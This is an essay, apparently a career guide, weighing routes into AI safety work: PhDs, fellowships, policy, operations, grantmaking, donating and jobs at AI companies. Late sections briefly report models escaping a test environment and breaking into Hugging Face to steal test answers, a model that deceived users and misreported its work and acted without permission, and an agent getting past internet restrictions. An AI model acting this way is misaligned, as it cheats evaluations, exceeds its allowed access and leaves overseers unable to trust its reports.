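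That interval is wide because the estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. In testing, the study team's best method for sorting profiles wrongly accepted about 7% of unqualified people. Across 3.27 million employees, that error rate alone would produce about 240,000 false matches. The method also found only nine researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which the team calls implausibly low and blames on assumptions it had tuned for consultancies.

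They also ran a work trial, which is better evidence because the firms had to do some research. They approached 97 companies; 20 applied, and eight took part in July and August 2025. Each had three days to extend an existing method for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge so that it removed the knowledge in stages. The firms also had to connect their version to a set of tests, report progress daily, and hand in the code with a write-up.

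Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation for technical safety work. Two scored between 50% and 70% and earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, although two firms did the trial for free. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with eight attempts each, scored only 30–40%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so their scores are weak evidence about whether a firm would still beat an agent at this task.

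Eight firms that chose to apply are a small and favourable sample. Even so, the trial shows that good engineers can do a well-specified piece of safety research within days, without a career in the field. It also supports the MATS finding about senior people, because even very competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the direction and take responsibility for it. Hiring these firms would add people who can run experiments, but there would still be a shortage of people who can choose which experiments to run. A newcomer who plans to offer only engineering can expect to compete with these firms as well as with AI.

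### Four ways to close a gap

The main ways to prepare are a PhD, an engineering job in industry, a bootcamp or fellowship, and studying alone.

| Route | What it teaches best | What it tends to leave out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | Coming up with research ideas, judging them and writing them up | Whether a result matters for safety | Usually four to six years on low pay |
| Engineering job | Building and fixing large systems quickly | Choosing research questions | Years spent on someone else's priorities, though on a good salary |
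| Bootcamp or fellowship | Practical machine learning in a bootcamp, or research under a mentor in a fellowship | Long projects and proof of independence | Up to several months, usually full-time, and stiff competition for fellowships |
| Self-study | The basics, and small experiments | Feedback and references | Months of unpaid time, with a high risk of drifting |

Gleave recommends a PhD to people who want to lead research, but thinks most other roles don't need one. Testing an idea can take six months, but a good supervisor can often see within a week that it won't work, so a student learns from many more ideas than they could test. PhD students also learn to compare results against a baseline and to repeat an experiment to see how much the result varies, habits that Gleave often finds missing in safety research by people without close mentoring. He admits that a PhD does very little to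 teach someone which results matter for safety, so students have to learn that from workshops, internships or safety researchers.

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who started one in Germany and quit, is much less positive. Projects ran for months before any positive feedback, supervisors might meet students once a week and know little about their topic, and there wasn't enough computing power for many experiments. The writer also saw a lot of unhappiness. A commenter on Gleave's post was harsher, saying many PhDs teach bad methods and unclear writing. Gleave accepted much of this, but thought most students he had seen under imperfect supervisors still became fine researchers.

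Much of this disagreement is about supervisors, so an applicant can partly settle it by asking a professor's current students how often they get useful feedback. A PhD also helps with the shortage of mentors, because a student supervised by an ordinary machine-learning professor takes no time from a senior alignment researcher. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out that the student may also take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety. But admission takes preparation too. For a top-20 machine-learning programme, 80,000 Hours suggests something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, which can take a year or two as a research assistant. A PhD is also a poor choice if human research will stop mattering before the student finishes, although *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that students can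 leave early if something better comes up.

Engineering jobs suit people who want to carry out research more than direct it. Gleave thinks people learn execution faster in these jobs than in a PhD, and that a year or two in one can be a good start even for a future research lead. The jobs are worse for learning to choose questions, because managers often set the agenda. He also warns that a high salary can be hard to give up, and suggests keeping to a strict budget. In the quickest success story, described in *AI safety researcher career review* in 2021, an engineer got a safety job after six weeks of preparation, when a PhD might have taken him six years. Employers have become much choosier since then.

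A fellowship is the most direct way to get a reference that employers trust. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who mentors for MATS, says in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025) that people new to his area can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. He supervises them through weekly check-ins, which made more difference than he expected. But unlike most PhD students, fellows take up the time of the mentors who are in shortest supply. A bootcamp uses much less of that time, but it mostly teaches technique, so its graduates still need a project that shows they can do research.

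Nanda thinks people can learn his field alone, because it has good teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He suggests spending at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, including writing a small language model from scratch. Learners would then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, reviewing what went wrong after each one. Next they would work on longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping a project after each sprint unless it looks really promising. This approach probably works less well in fields where experiments are slow. 80,000 Hours finds that many people who try to learn alone struggle without structure or a mentor.

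### When preparation becomes delay

A plan to build skills first can unintentionally go on for years because there is always something else to learn. Nanda often sees academic newcomers spend months reading papers before they write any code. One reader of his guide admitted to following links until an article recommended a different path, then believing that article until the next one recommended something else. This kind of preparation doesn't take up a mentor's time, but it does little to improve the person's skills.

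Applying can take just as much time. *Stop applying and get to work* (2025) describes about seven months spent mostly applying for jobs and fellowships, and concludes that this was practice at looking competent. It advises people to pick a risk they care about, find out who is working on it, and offer them specific help for free. This only suits someone with savings and a lot of self-discipline, and badly chosen help still takes up a busy researcher's time. But it can lead to what employers most want, a colleague who has seen the person work.

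Todd's advice to 80,000 Hours listeners puts a limit on the delay. He suggests spending about three months on a crash course, conversations with people in the field, a small project to show employers, and as many applications as possible. Only someone who gets no offers would then spend a year or two building a useful skill, perhaps at a start-up or in government. On this plan people don't have to guess whether they are ready, because employers tell them. A rejection is a noisy answer, though, and applicants can look for better evidence in their own work:

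- They have taken a vague question, turned it into a project and finished it without someone telling them each next step. The code or write-up is public, so an employer can check.
- They regularly catch mistakes in what a coding agent gives them, including results that look fine.
- A researcher whom employers trust has worked with them closely enough to describe their weaknesses as well as their strengths.
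- For theoretical work, they have ideas about an open problem or experience proving theorems and designing algorithms. ARC listed these among its signs of fit, along with broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science and having thought a lot about alignment, and as of 2023 it was open to people with no research background.

Few people applying for a first job will have all of these. Someone who has none after a year of preparation should probably change their approach before preparing for another year. Todd suggests that applicants ask people at the organisations they hope to join what to do next to be in the best position for the job in three months.

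## The case for policy, operations, management, grantmaking or donating instead

The shortage of mentors also gives someone who could do alignment research a reason to do something else. If promising researchers are easier to find than people who can manage, fund or employ them, she may get more research done by taking one of those jobs than by doing research herself. Some other jobs, such as writing AI laws and protecting models from theft, matter for reasons besides increasing the amount of research.

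Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that people no longer need to be theorists or policy people to help, because there is now probably a use for whatever skills they have. That gives people more options, but it isn't a reason for a good researcher to stop doing research unless her counterfactual impact would be greater in the other job.

### The multiplier argument

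A research manager helps researchers choose projects, notices when they are stuck, and tells them when to give up on one. This might be more useful than doing research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher would produce 1 unit of useful work a year on her own. If she instead managed five junior researchers and raised their output from 0.6 units each to 0.9, the team's total would rise from 3.0 units to 4.5, so she would add 1.5 units rather than 1.

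The comparison changes if other people could do either job:

| Who else is available | What she adds as a researcher | What she adds as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A manager who would get each junior to 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The same manager, and a researcher who would produce 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The table leaves out what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job. If nobody else could manage the team, she would only have to raise each junior's output by 0.2 units to match her own research. If a decent alternative manager is available, having five people to supervise isn't enough to settle whether she should manage. Multipliers also make double counting easy. If each junior claims 0.9 units and she claims 1.5, the team has claimed 6.0 units after producing 4.5.

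The little evidence available suggests that the runner-up is usually further behind in non-research jobs. People who run training programmes for the field reported in 2026 that research postings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research postings often attract between zero and five, even when hundreds apply. That would make the first or third row of the table more realistic than the second. But the people who reported this were about to launch a programme for non-researchers, and they didn't name the employers.

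Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, applies the multiplier argument to whole organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he says that applications from prospective mentors grow by 50% a year, while the number of researchers who end up working in the field grows by only 25%. At 25% a year, a field grows about sixfold in eight years. Kidd would like it to grow 10 to 100 times, which would take 33% to 78% a year over the same period. He thinks training programmes and founders are the main constraint.

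Some people who replied to him thought his own programme showed the problem with this. One wrote that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because it is very hard to get other people to work on the right problem without drifting to an easier and useless one. This commenter thought MATS had drifted in this way by replacing mentors who worked on the core of alignment. Another, who had judged grant applications for a long time, claimed that half the participants finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

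Kidd disagrees, pointing out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of participants' technical ability have risen. His critic replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying to get well-paid machine-learning jobs. They may both be right, since Kidd is talking about technical skill and his critic about understanding the risk. Neither offered evidence on how much the graduates' work reduces the risk.

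The objection applies to the manager in the illustration too. If her five juniors are working on something that doesn't matter, she adds nothing, however well she manages them. So the people with the best case for moving into management may be researchers with good judgement about what to work on, though they also have the most to give up by moving.

### What employers advertise for

The broadest data on demand come from 80,000 Hours' job board, which carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026. Postings are tagged with the main skills they require, often more than one. An analysis of the tags found research on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, operations and information security on 19% each, and management on 14%. The analysis also grouped some employers by simple rules, such as whether the name contained "university", and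 identified leadership jobs by titles such as "director" or "head".

| Employer or type of job | Postings | Most common tags |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| Public institutions | 386 | Policy 55%, research 48%, software engineering 24% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
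| Leadership jobs at any employer | 349 | Management 52%, operations 36%, policy 34% |

Research is the most common tag, but it covers much more than alignment, so its frequency seems to be only weak evidence against the idea that the field needs people in other roles more. Of the 1,571 postings tagged research, 414 are also tagged policy, so at least a quarter of the research postings probably involve studying laws or institutions. Only 8.6% of leadership jobs are tagged research.

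Job postings are a poor measure of scarcity because they show what employers want but not how many good people apply. An employer might also advertise one job twice or hire three people from one posting. Employers fill many senior jobs through people they know, without using a job board, so the table probably understates the demand for leaders. The tags cover only the main skills, so a director's job without a research tag may still require a good understanding of the research.

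More than half of the postings came from employers that fit none of the groups, and 215 of the 386 public-sector postings came from Britain's AI Security Institute. The operations figures are somewhat too high because the operations tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. The data show that someone who would rather not do research has plenty of jobs to apply for, but they can't show that she would be hard to replace in one.

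### Policy and security

People in policy and governance brief officials, draft rules and technical standards, lobby legislators, do legal research, or write an AI company's internal policies. They need to know how a particular government works, and to put up with slow processes and partial wins. The jobs are hard to fill partly because people usually have to live in or near Washington to work on American policy, or in Brussels to work on European policy. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy.

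Still, there is very little public evidence on which policy skills are scarce. The most thorough survey of governance employers dates from 2023, when they mostly wanted people who could develop a research agenda. Newer unpublished data suggest a need for experienced political operators, and for people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Someone able to do alignment research already has the technical knowledge and could learn about policy on the job or in a fellowship.

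About 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for this work and probably train several hundred a year. Most get plenty of applications, but at least a few have left places empty. Few applicants may have met the requirements, or the programmes may have been too cautious.

Information security is more plausibly a neglected speciality. Almost half of the AI companies' job postings require it, and very few programmes train people in it for AI safety. The newest models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which makes future demand hard to predict. They might take over much of the security work or create a lot more of it.

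### Operations

Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, recruitment, events and other work that would otherwise take up researchers' time. Without a good head of operations, a small organisation may be unable to hire more researchers. Organisations report that senior operations posts are among the hardest to fill, because most candidates who care about AI safety are junior and the experienced ones usually don't know the field.

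How hard these jobs are to fill depends a lot on the employer. In interviews with a handful of organisations in 2026, several said that open hiring rounds had produced few good candidates, and one that matches people with jobs said about half of its roles were close to operations. A small research organisation said it had no such problem, having just hired someone through a referral. (The interviewers were themselves trying to get into this kind of work, and said so.)

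People in the field also disagree about how much an operations manager has to know about AI. Several interviewees thought an experienced professional could learn enough in weeks, and one organisation had hired someone with no background in AI safety who did so and made the organisation much more efficient. Someone who runs training programmes thought it took months and often didn't work, because a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week. The answer may depend on the job, since an accountant can learn what she needs fairly quickly, but someone choosing mentors for a fellowship has to make judgements about research.

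An alignment researcher who likes organising things should look at running a fellowship or a conference, where her knowledge would be useful. It would be wasted on the accounts, which an outsider can do just as well.

### Grantmaking

Grantmakers decide which projects get a philanthropist's money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), besides reading proposals they look for people with good ideas, ask former colleagues what an applicant is like to work with, and sometimes invent a project and find someone to start it. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, describes two researchers leaving a major AI company who wanted to found an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks Coefficient Giving would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

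There may be only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. That estimate, from March 2026, took about 20 minutes to make, and its author had low confidence in it. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argues for hiring more in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). He expects a new hire to move more than $30 million in the first year. He says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves that money unspent for another year, and that his organisation often ends a hiring round with fewer people than it wanted. He was recruiting when he wrote this. 80,000 Hours supports the claim too, but it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so its support isn't independent.

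The replies to Muehlhauser were sceptical. The writer Scott Alexander, who has worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, said he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient Giving needs more staff to find good uses for money if it's that easy. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, that others are waiting because nobody has had time to review them, and that extra spending can be useful without being good enough to fund. He also expected the new hires to spend most of their time planning strategy and creating projects, which takes far longer than approving applications.

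Another commenter divided a rough count of 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, or about three average-sized organisations. That doesn't sound like too few grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied that the count of 1,400 was too low, and that the relevant number is how many more people could do useful work if someone funded them. This is a fair reply, but nobody has counted those people.

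Several commenters were angrier. They had read for years that the field was desperate for people, applied, and been turned down. One argued that an employer who rejects qualified applicants for a supposedly critical job isn't short of talent. The requirements have also been confusing. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, once told Alexander that grantmakers needed to be relatively senior, and later clarified that they don't. Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom directed a lot of funding within 18 months. He also said he can hire only a limited number of beginners before he needs more managers.

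Muehlhauser's description also implies that the new grantmaker deserves credit for only part of the $30 million, because without her the money would still be spent, but a year later. If, as a guess, money spent a year later does 20% less good, she adds the equivalent of $6 million. How that compares with doing research depends on how valuable a researcher is, and estimates differ enormously. Stein-Perlman, who studies how philanthropists should set priorities, values one researcher at around $10 million a year in extra donations, depending on the person. He assumes that a year of work by all AI safety nonprofits is worth 50 billion times as much as an extra dollar, and credits the researcher with a five-thousandth of that. By his estimate, the grantmaker adds less than the researcher. The informal grantmaking survey implied about $620,000 for an academic, and if that is for a year's work,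 she adds as much as nearly ten academics.

The calculation probably underestimates the value of grantmakers who create projects, since a project that otherwise would never have existed is worth more than one that otherwise would have started late. It also leaves out the harm a bad grant can do by funding work that sets the field back. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret some of their grants.

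### Founding and leading organisations

Founders use money and ideas to create organisations where researchers can work, so someone who starts a good one might employ dozens of people. There are plausible reasons to expect a shortage of founders. Kidd thinks the cautious, theory-minded people who worry most about AI rarely start companies. Incubators and funders also want evidence that a founder is credible, and the usual way to earn credibility is to do research, which screens out people whose talent is building organisations.

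But the 2026 review of the field's hiring needs acknowledges that the evidence for a shortage of founders is anecdotal. It found no figures on how many AI safety organisations start each year or how many survive, and no incubator that had reported too few promising applicants. There are stories of organisations that spent a long time searching for leaders more generally. The shortage might also be invisible from outside, because when a director leaves, a researcher often takes over out of duty.

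Founding is also the option where a mistake can do the most damage. When Kidd asked for more founders, the commenter who had criticised MATS pointed out that the most obvious founders in AI safety are the people who started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. He expected many young people encouraged to found something to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of two such start-ups from the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The commenter replied that selling training environments had only just become profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear.

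He still favoured new organisations if their founders understood the problem. A company with a bad product loses customers, but a nonprofit can train people in useless research for years, so he wanted founders who could tell useful research from useless. He suggested they publish their views first to show that they could. A researcher considering this route could publish hers without leaving her job.

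### Earning to give

People can support alignment research by keeping a well-paid job and donating part of their income. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* bases its case for this mainly on uncertainty. Nobody can predict the distant effects of trying to steer humanity's future, and people disagree about which effects would be good. Preventing extinction might, for example, allow factory farming to spread to other planets, which would be terrible if animal suffering counts for a lot. Donors can easily divide their money among causes favored by different moral views, and can redirect it the next year if they change their minds. Changing direction or working on several causes is much harder for a specialist who has spent ten years building a reputation in one field.

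The essay supports its case with Karnofsky's argument that even if one of ten causes looks five times as good as the others, a funder should still spread its money, because each extra dollar given to a cause does less good. That is reasonable for a foundation with billions to spend, but one engineer's salary won't exhaust the best opportunities in any cause. A commenter pointed out a deeper problem, which is that if we really have no idea whether AI safety work does good or harm, we have no reason to support it at all, with money or time. Donating doesn't avoid this uncertainty, since the essay's own example of help that may have backfired is a philanthropic grant to OpenAI.

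The essay also argues, more practically, that AI may soon do most intellectual work better than people, so money could buy research from AI systems when human researchers have little to add. It accepts that this plan could fail, because aligned superintelligence might solve the world's problems without donations, or a catastrophe might come before the donor has saved much. It recommends earning to give mainly to people who think they have a decade or more, or who are very well suited to a high-paying career.

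The main objection to donating is that the field already has more money than it can spend. *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, a 2026 LessWrong post, estimates that donors will give about $1.6 billion to AI safety nonprofits this year. An engineer who gives $100,000 adds about 1/16,000 of that amount. If grantmakers' time limits spending, her donation to a large fund may wait behind money the fund already has.

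Yet *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* concludes that the field spends too little and that extra money still does a lot of good. Much of the expected wealth belongs to Anthropic shareholders who can't sell yet. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025), who usually gives away half his income, was considering using savings to give more, because donations now can help organisations grow enough to use the larger sums later. Muehlhauser's reply to Alexander also supports the case for small donations. Groups that want to depend less on Coefficient Giving find other people's money harder to get, and a small donor can give to them directly without waiting for Muehlhauser's staff.

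She does have to choose the recipients herself, part-time and without a grantmaker's inside information. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* says that Coefficient Giving's evaluations regularly take months, and few donors will put in that much work. She can save time by following a grantmaker she trusts, or by supporting a group whose work she knows first-hand.

The dollar value placed on a researcher's work matters more than any of this. Suppose a software engineer could donate $200,000 a year. If an average researcher contributes $10 million, which is Stein-Perlman's figure, her donations would be worth 2% of that, and she would do more good as a researcher even if she were only a tenth as good as the average. If the figure is $620,000, her donations would be worth about a third of it, and a tenth of the average would no longer be enough, so she would do more good by keeping her job and donating.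 Newcomers are usually well below average, so the choice can be close for anyone who expects to be a weak researcher or can donate a lot.

### Why research still attracts more people

In most companies and governments, people compete to become the boss because the boss gets more money and status. In AI safety, running an organisation often brings little more money or status than technical research does, and it carries more risk and responsibility. Kidd adds that researchers get better access to shared offices and advisers, and that well-known podcasts mostly interview founders who also do research. Grantmakers get even less recognition, since much of their work is confidential. One told 80,000 Hours that grantmakers shouldn't expect social credit for a lot of the good they do.

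Training programmes also push people towards research. About 20 research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, compared with about 300 across around seven programmes for journalists, founders, policy staff and other non-researchers. Most people who organise university AI safety groups study computer science and want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better, even though they ought to be natural recruits for operations or training work.

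This preference for research makes some sense if leaders need research judgement to avoid expanding the wrong work. But pay and prestige also draw people into research who would be better at something else. That leaves fewer good candidates for management jobs, so whoever takes one has a larger edge over the next-best candidate. A researcher who wouldn't mind losing credit can test whether she is good at management by supervising a junior colleague for a few months or running one round of a fellowship. If the juniors do no better with her help, she should probably return to her own research.

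## The case for and against working inside an AI company

A researcher who decides to work on alignment still has to choose where to do it, and much of the best-equipped research happens at the companies building the systems she is worried about. Working at an AI company can involve several different decisions, though people tend to argue about it as if it were one. An outsider can join a safety team, an employee who makes models more capable can keep that job while worrying about where it leads, and either of them can later leave for an outside organisation. An argument for one of these choices may not support the others. For example, access to unreleased models is a good reason to join a safety team, but it hardly justifies making those models more capable.

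### What a safety team offers

The fullest case for joining is in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which its advisers last revised substantially in August 2024. Safety researchers at these companies can use stronger models and more computing power than they could elsewhere, and they work with people who know how the models are built. Staff who write the rules for releasing a model work alongside the people who have to follow them. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Protecting a powerful model from theft, for example, is probably useful whoever built it. (80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president.)

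A more recent incident has strengthened the argument for joining a company to get access to its models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so nobody at a university could have studied it beforehand.

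A company can also influence its rivals. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, setting out how it would manage the risks of stronger models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example probably influenced them.

It is less clear whether the job is good training. 80,000 Hours considers it among the best sources of career capital in AI safety, and the pay is high enough that some people could donate a lot of it. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a forum post that advises against joining any of the leading companies, argues that these jobs are so hard to get that anyone good enough to do machine-learning research there could probably do it elsewhere, and that the companies offer little mentoring. This is a fair objection for research skills, but a weaker one for someone who wants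 to learn how companies train and release the most advanced models, since there are few other places to learn that.

### Whether safety work speeds up the companies

The main objection to joining is that it brings dangerous AI closer. The forum post's writer argues that most safety work at the companies either helps them scale up their models or gives them an excuse to do so, and leaves the hard problems unsolved. Training models on human ratings is again the usual example. 80,000 Hours accepts this example but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

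It also points out that slower progress isn't always safer. If computing power keeps growing while research stalls, later progress could come in a rush, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. And if one company is more careful than its rivals, helping it stay ahead might reduce risk, though this is a reason to join only for an applicant who is willing to assume a lot about that company.

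One commenter on the post said that raising the companies' chance of aligning superintelligence from 20% to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Another asked what the downside would be if nonprofit researchers, given enough time, had an 80% chance of solving the problem themselves.

Suppose that success by either group would be enough, and that their chances are independent. The overall chance of success is then 84%. The company researcher raises her group's chance by 0.01 percentage points, which matters only if the nonprofits fail. They have a 20% chance of failing, so she adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002 points, to the overall chance. If her work also leaves the nonprofits less time and lowers their chance by 0.0025 points, it cancels this gain, because the company has an 80% chance of failing and 0.0025 × 0.8 is also 0.002.

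That is 1/32,000 of the nonprofits' chance. If they have five years left and their chance is proportional to the time they get, she does net harm by speeding up AI by an hour and a half. If their chance is only 20%, the threshold is about 22 hours. So people who think outsiders could solve alignment have much more reason to worry about small accelerations. The commenter who favoured joining expected successful alignment to look like ordinary deep-learning work, which the companies are well placed to do.

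Another commenter asked how the companies would align their systems if they employed no alignment researchers. The post's writer replied that capabilities staff could follow a reliable method if outsiders published one. They probably could, but no such method exists yet. Until one does, somebody has to fix what goes wrong in each new model, and that is easier for people who can see the model during training.

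A researcher who expects to do more good than harm at an AI company may still do more good elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would produce 1 unit of useful work a year at a nonprofit and 1.5 at a company. If speeding up the company does 0.3 units of harm a year, the company job is still better, with a net benefit of 1.2 units. If the harm is 0.6 units, the net benefit falls to 0.9 and the nonprofit job is better.

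### Credibility, independence and having a say

Safety researchers may also help a company by making it look careful. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* raises the concern that companies use alignment work to avoid stricter rules and to recruit idealistic engineers, some of whom then work on capabilities. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other roles.

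Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Coefficient Giving, answered many of these objections when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design its models' character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he guesses that Anthropic does more good than harm, but is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic, though he admits that a fair comparison must include what its staff would otherwise be doing. He also thinks it can be right to do safety work at a harmful institution if the work itself helps.

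Carlsmith tries to limit how much credibility his move to Anthropic gives the company by stating his objections publicly. He says that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. This helps people who read his essay, but most new employees have no audience for a statement like this, and the public may notice only that another safety researcher has joined.

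He agreed with Anthropic in advance that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He can write about AI in general if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. An applicant who wants to keep speaking publicly should try to settle this before accepting an offer, when she has the most bargaining power. Until 2024 OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anthropic has also had secret agreements of this kind, but it no longer enforces them.

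Carlsmith concedes most to the critics on whether safety staff will get their way when it would cost the company a lot of money. He is wary of any argument for joining Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. The post is therefore right about the hardest case. But Carlsmith's argument for joining depends mostly on the many useful things a company can do at a lower cost, such as publishing evidence that its models are dangerous.

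The post's writer also doubts that a newcomer could be an effective whistleblower. Senior staff see the most sensitive information, and a whistleblower will probably lose access to it, so they have to choose the moment well. They may wait too long, because evidence that convinces an insider might not convince a politician. This is a good argument against taking a job mainly to become a whistleblower, but not against taking it for the research and being willing to speak up if necessary.

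Money may affect employees' judgement too. A commenter asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking Anthropic shares when his work might one day show that a model was unsafe to release. An Anthropic employee replied that their shares, half of which they had pledged to charity, didn't seem to influence them. The employee thought that the people one works and lives among distort one's views far more. Someone answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. That is hard to dispute, but if the employee is right about colleagues, giving up the shares wouldn't remove most of the bias.

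### What happened when safety and competition conflicted

The clearest recent case of safety testing stopping a release came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model deceived users more than its predecessor did, sometimes by misreporting what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Researchers raised these problems during internal testing, and OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint.

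The forum post proposed judging companies by whether they can notice that their efforts are failing and then stop scaling, a test it claimed every major company failed. But OpenAI did notice that its efforts were failing, and it gave up a launch. So the claim that safety staff never affect important decisions seems too strong.

But it was a fairly easy test. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want one that lies about its work, and it was under unusual scrutiny after a summer of security incidents. It delayed a release but kept competing to build more capable models. It had paused training on its most capable models the week before, after an agent got past its internet restrictions, but in late August it had begun training one much more powerful than the best it had released. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode is good evidence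 that safety staff can delay a faulty model by weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether they could stop a profitable one for a year.

Anthropic's record is also mixed. The company said in 2026 that it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. But it has also dropped a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks (The Straits Times, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, 2026).

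Many employees doubt that any company can slow down alone. In late July 2026, staff at several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication. By an early tally based on LinkedIn staff numbers, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. These percentages probably understate concern among researchers, because they cover staff in every kind of job.

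The letter is better evidence of what insiders believe than of how much power they have. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so signing didn't require staff to oppose their employers. Still, more than a thousand people signed without resigning, and their jobs are a large part of why the letter got attention.

### Why worried capabilities researchers stay

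In 2022 a LessWrong user asked capabilities researchers who were worried about their work why they stayed. The user guessed that the reasons were high pay, inertia, not knowing what else to do, and hope of steering the company from inside.

Insiders have since said more, mostly about rivals. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, said in a personal post that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Some who signed the July letter also expect enormous benefits from AI, including an end to disease, and don't want development to stop. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now partly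 wished they were harder to find.

People rarely say in public that they stay for the money, so its absence from these statements is weak evidence that pay doesn't influence them. 80,000 Hours has found that some employees stay longer than they think they should because they are paid so well, and calls this "golden handcuffs".

The argument about rivals is stronger for a company than for one of its employees. If Anthropic shut down, a less careful company might take the lead, but if one engineer leaves, Anthropic carries on slightly more slowly. She can't consistently believe both that her work is too small to speed up AI and that her departure would let a less careful company win. Either way, she should compare her present job with what she would do next.

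Another defence is that someone else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this convincing, because a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, and high salaries suggest that good replacements are scarce. One adviser it surveyed anonymously estimated that one more researcher adds about 1/6,000 to capabilities work, because about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. The adviser thought the experience might help safety much more later. But this estimate understates the contribution of someone on a small team that trains one of the world's strongest models.

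Another, more hopeful reason to stay is the chance to influence colleagues. An earlier 80,000 Hours career review argued that people who understand safety can be useful on ordinary AI research teams, where they can spread concern for it, especially if they become managers. The current guide is more cautious. It treats this influence as a bonus and advises against most jobs outside safety, governance and security unless a person trusts the company enough to be enthusiastic about its success. It adds that colleagues take criticism most seriously from high performers, which puts a capabilities researcher in an awkward position because she gains influence by being very good at the work that worries her.

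Employees can sometimes influence an AI company from inside. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees objected to the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. Political activities are easier to change than how fast the company trains its models. Someone who stays to influence her team could write down what she expects to change within a year, then check whether it did.

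### Leaving

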